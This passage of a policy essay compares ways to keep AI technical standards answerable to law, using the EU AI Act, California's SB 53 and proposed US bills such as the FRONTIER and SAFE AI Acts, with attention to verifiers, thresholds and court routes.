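Just Security recommends that technical and legal staff design each provision together. When one group writes a text and the other reviews it, the first group's vocabulary tends to stick. Joint drafting could also catch faults like the one in Articles 14 and 15 of the AI Act, which require human oversight and accuracy but don't specify which takes priority. An engineer might have asked what a provider should do if nobody can effectively oversee the most accurate version of its system, and the lawyers could then have set a priority or told the standards committee to set one.

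This would cost little beyond salaries, though few people are fluent in both fields. Just Security cites the 1978 Uniform Guidelines as a success. The EU's code of practice is a more recent attempt. Computer scientist Nuria Oliver and copyright lawyer Alexander Peukert chaired the group that wrote its transparency and copyright chapters. The group made robots.txt a clear minimum but left the choice of other protocols open because rights-holders had not agreed on one.

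The best objection to joint drafting is that ambiguity may be the result of political compromise. Nearly all the congressional staff whom Gluck and Bressman surveyed gave the need for consensus as a reason for ambiguity, and an engineer can point out a conflict but cannot make politicians resolve it. Just Security accepts that joint drafting would not give standards bodies more money or stop industry members from preferring loose specifications, though it would give those bodies clearer instructions.

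### Open records and confidential committees

Corporate Europe Observatory has proposed that the Commission treat the standards committee like one of its own expert groups. The experts' employers would then become public, consultants would name their clients, and anyone could read the minutes and working documents.

However, the internal rules of the two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, provide that working documents should stay within the organisations that cooperate in the work. Experts also assign CEN and CENELEC the rights to exploit what they contribute, and national members then sell the finished standard. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that anyone proposing to disclose a committee's membership or texts would have to assess the effect on this business model.

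That effect would depend heavily on what the committee disclosed. Someone who can download a nearly final draft for free has little reason to buy the standard, but disclosing who employs the drafters would not reduce sales. Minutes have no sale value, but an engineer may be less willing to describe how a product failed if competitors and journalists can read the account, and the frank discussion might move to private calls.

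The code of practice's drafters published three drafts and explained many of their changes, so outsiders could link some changes to industry's objections. This openness was easy for them because nobody sells the code.

The copyright policy of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC lets contributors keep using their own material as long as this does not harm the joint work, so a trade union or a company could probably publish the wording it proposed for a standard. CEN and CENELEC might object that the wording belonged to a confidential working document. Even if only a few participants published their proposals, readers could compare them with the final standard.

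### A text the regulator writes itself

Under Article 41 of the AI Act, the Commission can write "common specifications" if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline or deliver an inadequate standard. A provider that follows them gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a harmonised standard. A provider that doesn't must justify its own solution as at least equivalent, so common specifications put more pressure on companies than a voluntary standard.

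The standards were late, but in February 2026 the European Commission still had no plans to use this power. It said that standards reflect the state of the art and a consensus among industry and society, and that it preferred to help the committee finish them. It also said it might issue guidance to fill the gap. Guidance is quicker to produce, but it gives no presumption of conformity and a court can ignore it, so a provider that followed it would still bear most of the legal risk.

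The Commission has already adopted common specifications for the highest-risk diagnostic tests, including blood tests for HIV. These specifications, adopted in 2022, set minimum accuracy levels for detecting infection, which was possible because laboratories can agree on which blood samples contain the virus. People don't agree in the same way on which applicants an employer should have hired, so the Commission would struggle as much as a committee to set an error rate for hiring software. Common specifications are better suited to requirements that can be checked, such as what a system must record in its logs.

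### Getting an answer sooner

From May 2018 Meta argued that it could show people personalised advertising because this was necessary for its contract with them. Ireland's data protection authority, which supervises Meta in Europe, accepted that reading in its draft decision. Other national authorities objected, and the dispute went to the European Data Protection Board, which has at most two months to settle such cases. The Board rejected Meta's reading in a binding decision in December 2022, and the Irish authority fined the company €390 million in January 2023. The complaints had been filed more than four and a half years earlier, on the day the GDPR first applied, so a deadline for the first investigation would have saved far more time than a faster appeal.

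References to the Court of Justice can also come late. IAB Europe's consent framework had been in use for four years when a Belgian court referred questions about it, and the answers took about another year and a half. Advocacy groups can shorten the wait by preparing a test case before a law applies, as long as the law lets somebody sue.

According to the European Commission, only member states and the European Parliament can formally object to a harmonised standard. The Commission then keeps the standard, restricts it or withdraws it. Even a government's objection can fail. In 2015 Germany objected to standards for building products such as wood flooring, arguing that they did not deal properly with harmful emissions. The Commission kept the standards, and the Court of Justice dismissed Germany's last appeals in *Germany v Commission* (2020).

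One reform would let groups such as ANEC, ETUC and Equinet, which already follow the AI committee's work, formally object to standards. Companies might demand the same right, but they could make little use of it against strict standards, because the only ground for a formal objection is that a standard fails to satisfy the law's requirements. Frequent objections would, however, leave providers unsure whether to build to a standard that the Commission might withdraw.

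Some people affected by AI systems already have an indirect route to court. The AI Act added itself to the list of laws under which approved consumer organisations can sue on consumers' behalf. Such an organisation might bring a case about credit-scoring software, and the judge could then ask the Court of Justice what the standard means. Job applicants probably don't count as consumers, so this route would not help people rejected by hiring software.

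The FRONTIER Act, a US bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, included a fast route to court for AI developers. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could get an expedited hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to a federal court in Washington. Judges would soon begin to define "imminent", but only in cases where a developer thought the government had gone too far, because nobody could use this route to challenge the secretary's failure to act.

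### Dates for numbers to lapse

The four-fifths rule has lasted since 1978 although its threshold was a compromise, and banks worked under the 2011 guidance on model risk for fifteen years. A review date makes an agency reconsider a threshold. An expiry date is stronger, because the threshold lapses unless someone renews it.

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) relied on periodic review. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would reconsider the rules for developers' safety frameworks every year and the compute and spending thresholds every two years. The under secretary would also publish the reasons for each decision on the thresholds. An outside verifier would lose its licence if new technology made its methods obsolete, so verifiers would in effect have to keep their methods up to date.

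But the under secretary could only raise the thresholds. The bill set the compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations, the same as in California's SB 53. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithms become six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 3 × 10²⁴ after two years. At the first review, the under secretary might find that dangerous models had dropped below the threshold but would have no power to lower it. The drafters probably wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies, but a review clause has to allow changes in both directions to keep up with the technology.

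If a rule expires while an agency is short of staff or legislators are deadlocked, companies are left with their own readings again. Employers may soon be in that position if the EEOC repeals the Uniform Guidelines without replacing their method for validating a test. Frequent reviews also give lobbyists more chances to weaken a rule. A sensible compromise would keep an old threshold in force until the agency replaces it, but require the agency to explain publicly why the threshold still makes sense.

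### Evaluators and the people who supervise them

Illinois has gone further than California by requiring independent audits of large AI developers. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* describes this requirement as the main distinguishing feature of the Illinois law. Three federal proposals would build on the idea, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

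| Proposal, December 2026 | Sponsors | Who evaluates the models | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government staff inside the companies | Government safety standards and power to block a release |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Government approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan | Independent verification organisations | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding safety standards |

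None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, whereas the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties like those in SB 53. Obernolte, who led the July bill with Trahan, has not formally joined the revised version. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, but most of its measures would take 18 months to take effect.

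The July text gives the clearest account of how private verification might work. An organisation applying for a verifier's licence would submit its proposed benchmarks and methods, and the under secretary would have to find every part of the plan adequate. The largest developers would each hire a licensed verifier, which could see unredacted records at any time and would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, prefers private verification to writing detailed technical standards into law, because verification draws on industry specialists and can adapt as practices change.

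The developer would still choose its verifier, so verifiers that want repeat business would have a reason to be lenient. The July bill tried to limit this with rules on funding and independence, and with an annual report on the verification market by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. A verifier could also lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had already reported the weakness and the developer had failed to fix it. The threat of losing a licence is a strong incentive, but the penalty applies only after something has gone wrong.

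In a September letter to Senate leaders published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition that includes Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked for binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits. Representative Sara Jacobs made a similar case for the SAFE AI Act, saying that "no industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

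The most serious objection is that the science may not be ready. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework rely on methods that do not yet exist. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, so developers may not be able to wait for these methods. The first auditors will therefore have to choose many of their own methods, and later auditors and regulators may well copy them.

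Governments that use private evaluators still need their own experts, because an official has to judge whether an evaluator's plan is adequate. The European Commission, for example, used to rely on outside consultants to assess harmonised standards, and serious faults were often found only when a finished standard was up for approval. For the AI Act, it decided to do the assessment in-house.

Only seven officials follow the standards committee, and about a dozen reviewed its drafts. Those figures cover just the work on standards. The AI Office also has to supervise the developers of the most capable models, and the people who drafted the code's safety chapter wanted 100 staff in the office's safety unit alone.

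The American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models and writes voluntary guidelines. It has had no statute of its own, so in 2025 the department could rename it and change its mission without a vote in Congress. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to establish the center in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A broader draft by Obernolte and Trahan that month would have authorised $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

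Under the July FRONTIER Act, a company counted as "very large" only if it spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. That averages at least $3.3 billion a year, or 33 times the center's proposed budget, and the center would have to supervise several such companies. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* makes a related criticism of the July bill, which gave a new official 180 days to write three sets of rules. Europe's standards committee took more than three years to get its first AI Act standard cited.

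### Three clauses under one test

Just Security's test is whether a regulator can judge a provider's compliance against something other than the provider's own choices. The test gives different results for three real clauses.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and providers must state the level and the metrics in the instructions for use. Suppose a provider declares that its hiring software is 92% accurate, meaning that it agrees with recruiters' past decisions 92% of the time. If those recruiters rejected 92 of every 100 applicants, a program that rejected everyone would score just as well. An inspector could check the arithmetic, but the provider chose both the metric and the target. Until a standard or a common specification prescribes a better measure, the clause gives the inspector no independent way to judge whether the accuracy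 is appropriate. If that text fixed only the measure and left the target to the provider, an inspector could at least compare providers.

**SB 53's framework clause** requires a large developer to follow its own published safety framework, so the law deliberately makes the company's choices the standard. The law also refers to "industry-consensus best practices", but those are largely the choices of the company's competitors. The clause therefore fails to keep technical readings answerable to the law, although it does let the attorney general enforce the company's promise. An annual audit, which the July FRONTIER Act would have required, would provide better evidence of compliance with the framework but leave the standard unchanged.

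**The SAFE AI Act's clause on the pace of development** comes closest to passing. It would let CAISI require each developer to set and keep to limits on how fast its models improve, or on the resources used to build them. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". In the wording Hashim and colleagues quote, the developer sets the limit, so the clause's effect depends heavily on whether CAISI can reject a loose one. They read the clause as letting CAISI effectively ban fully automated AI research, which implies that CAISI can reject loose limits.

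The result would also depend on what the bound measured. An inspector could check a limit on computing power against chips and electricity use. A limit on capability growth requires capability tests, and the developer knows best which tests its model will do badly on. Government evaluators inside the company could choose the tests themselves, which is the strongest reason for having them there. "Meaningful human oversight" would still need a definition, and if CAISI left that to each company, this part of the clause would fail too.

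### What each view would accept

People who share Edelman's view would favour the proposals that stop companies' own practices from becoming the legal standard, including common specifications, government evaluators, declared affiliations and a right for affected groups to object. They would be wary of private verifiers, because a verifier's certificate could become one more structure that judges accept without asking whether it works, especially if the developer pays for it.

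Selbst and colleagues' argument leads to different priorities. Government authorship would not reassure them much, because a specification written by Commission officials can lose as much of a legal idea as one written by companies. They would favor joint drafting if the drafters considered the recruiters who use a hiring tool as well as its scores. They would also have reason to support review dates and rights to object, because both let people reopen a question that a metric had seemed to settle.

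Defenders of delegation could accept licensed verifiers, better-staffed regulators and regular reviews. They would want common specifications to remain a last resort, and would probably support open records only as long as companies kept sending their best engineers.

Lawyers who trust courts to have the last word would care most about faster rulings and wider rights to sue. Common specifications should not trouble them, because the Court of Justice can annul the Commission's decision to adopt one. They would mainly insist that no certificate from a verifier or a standards body should prevent a judge from examining the facts.

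Declaring affiliations should be acceptable to all four groups and costs almost nothing. The groups disagree most about private verifiers. Illinois will probably provide the first evidence on whether auditors will tell the developers who hired them not to release a model.
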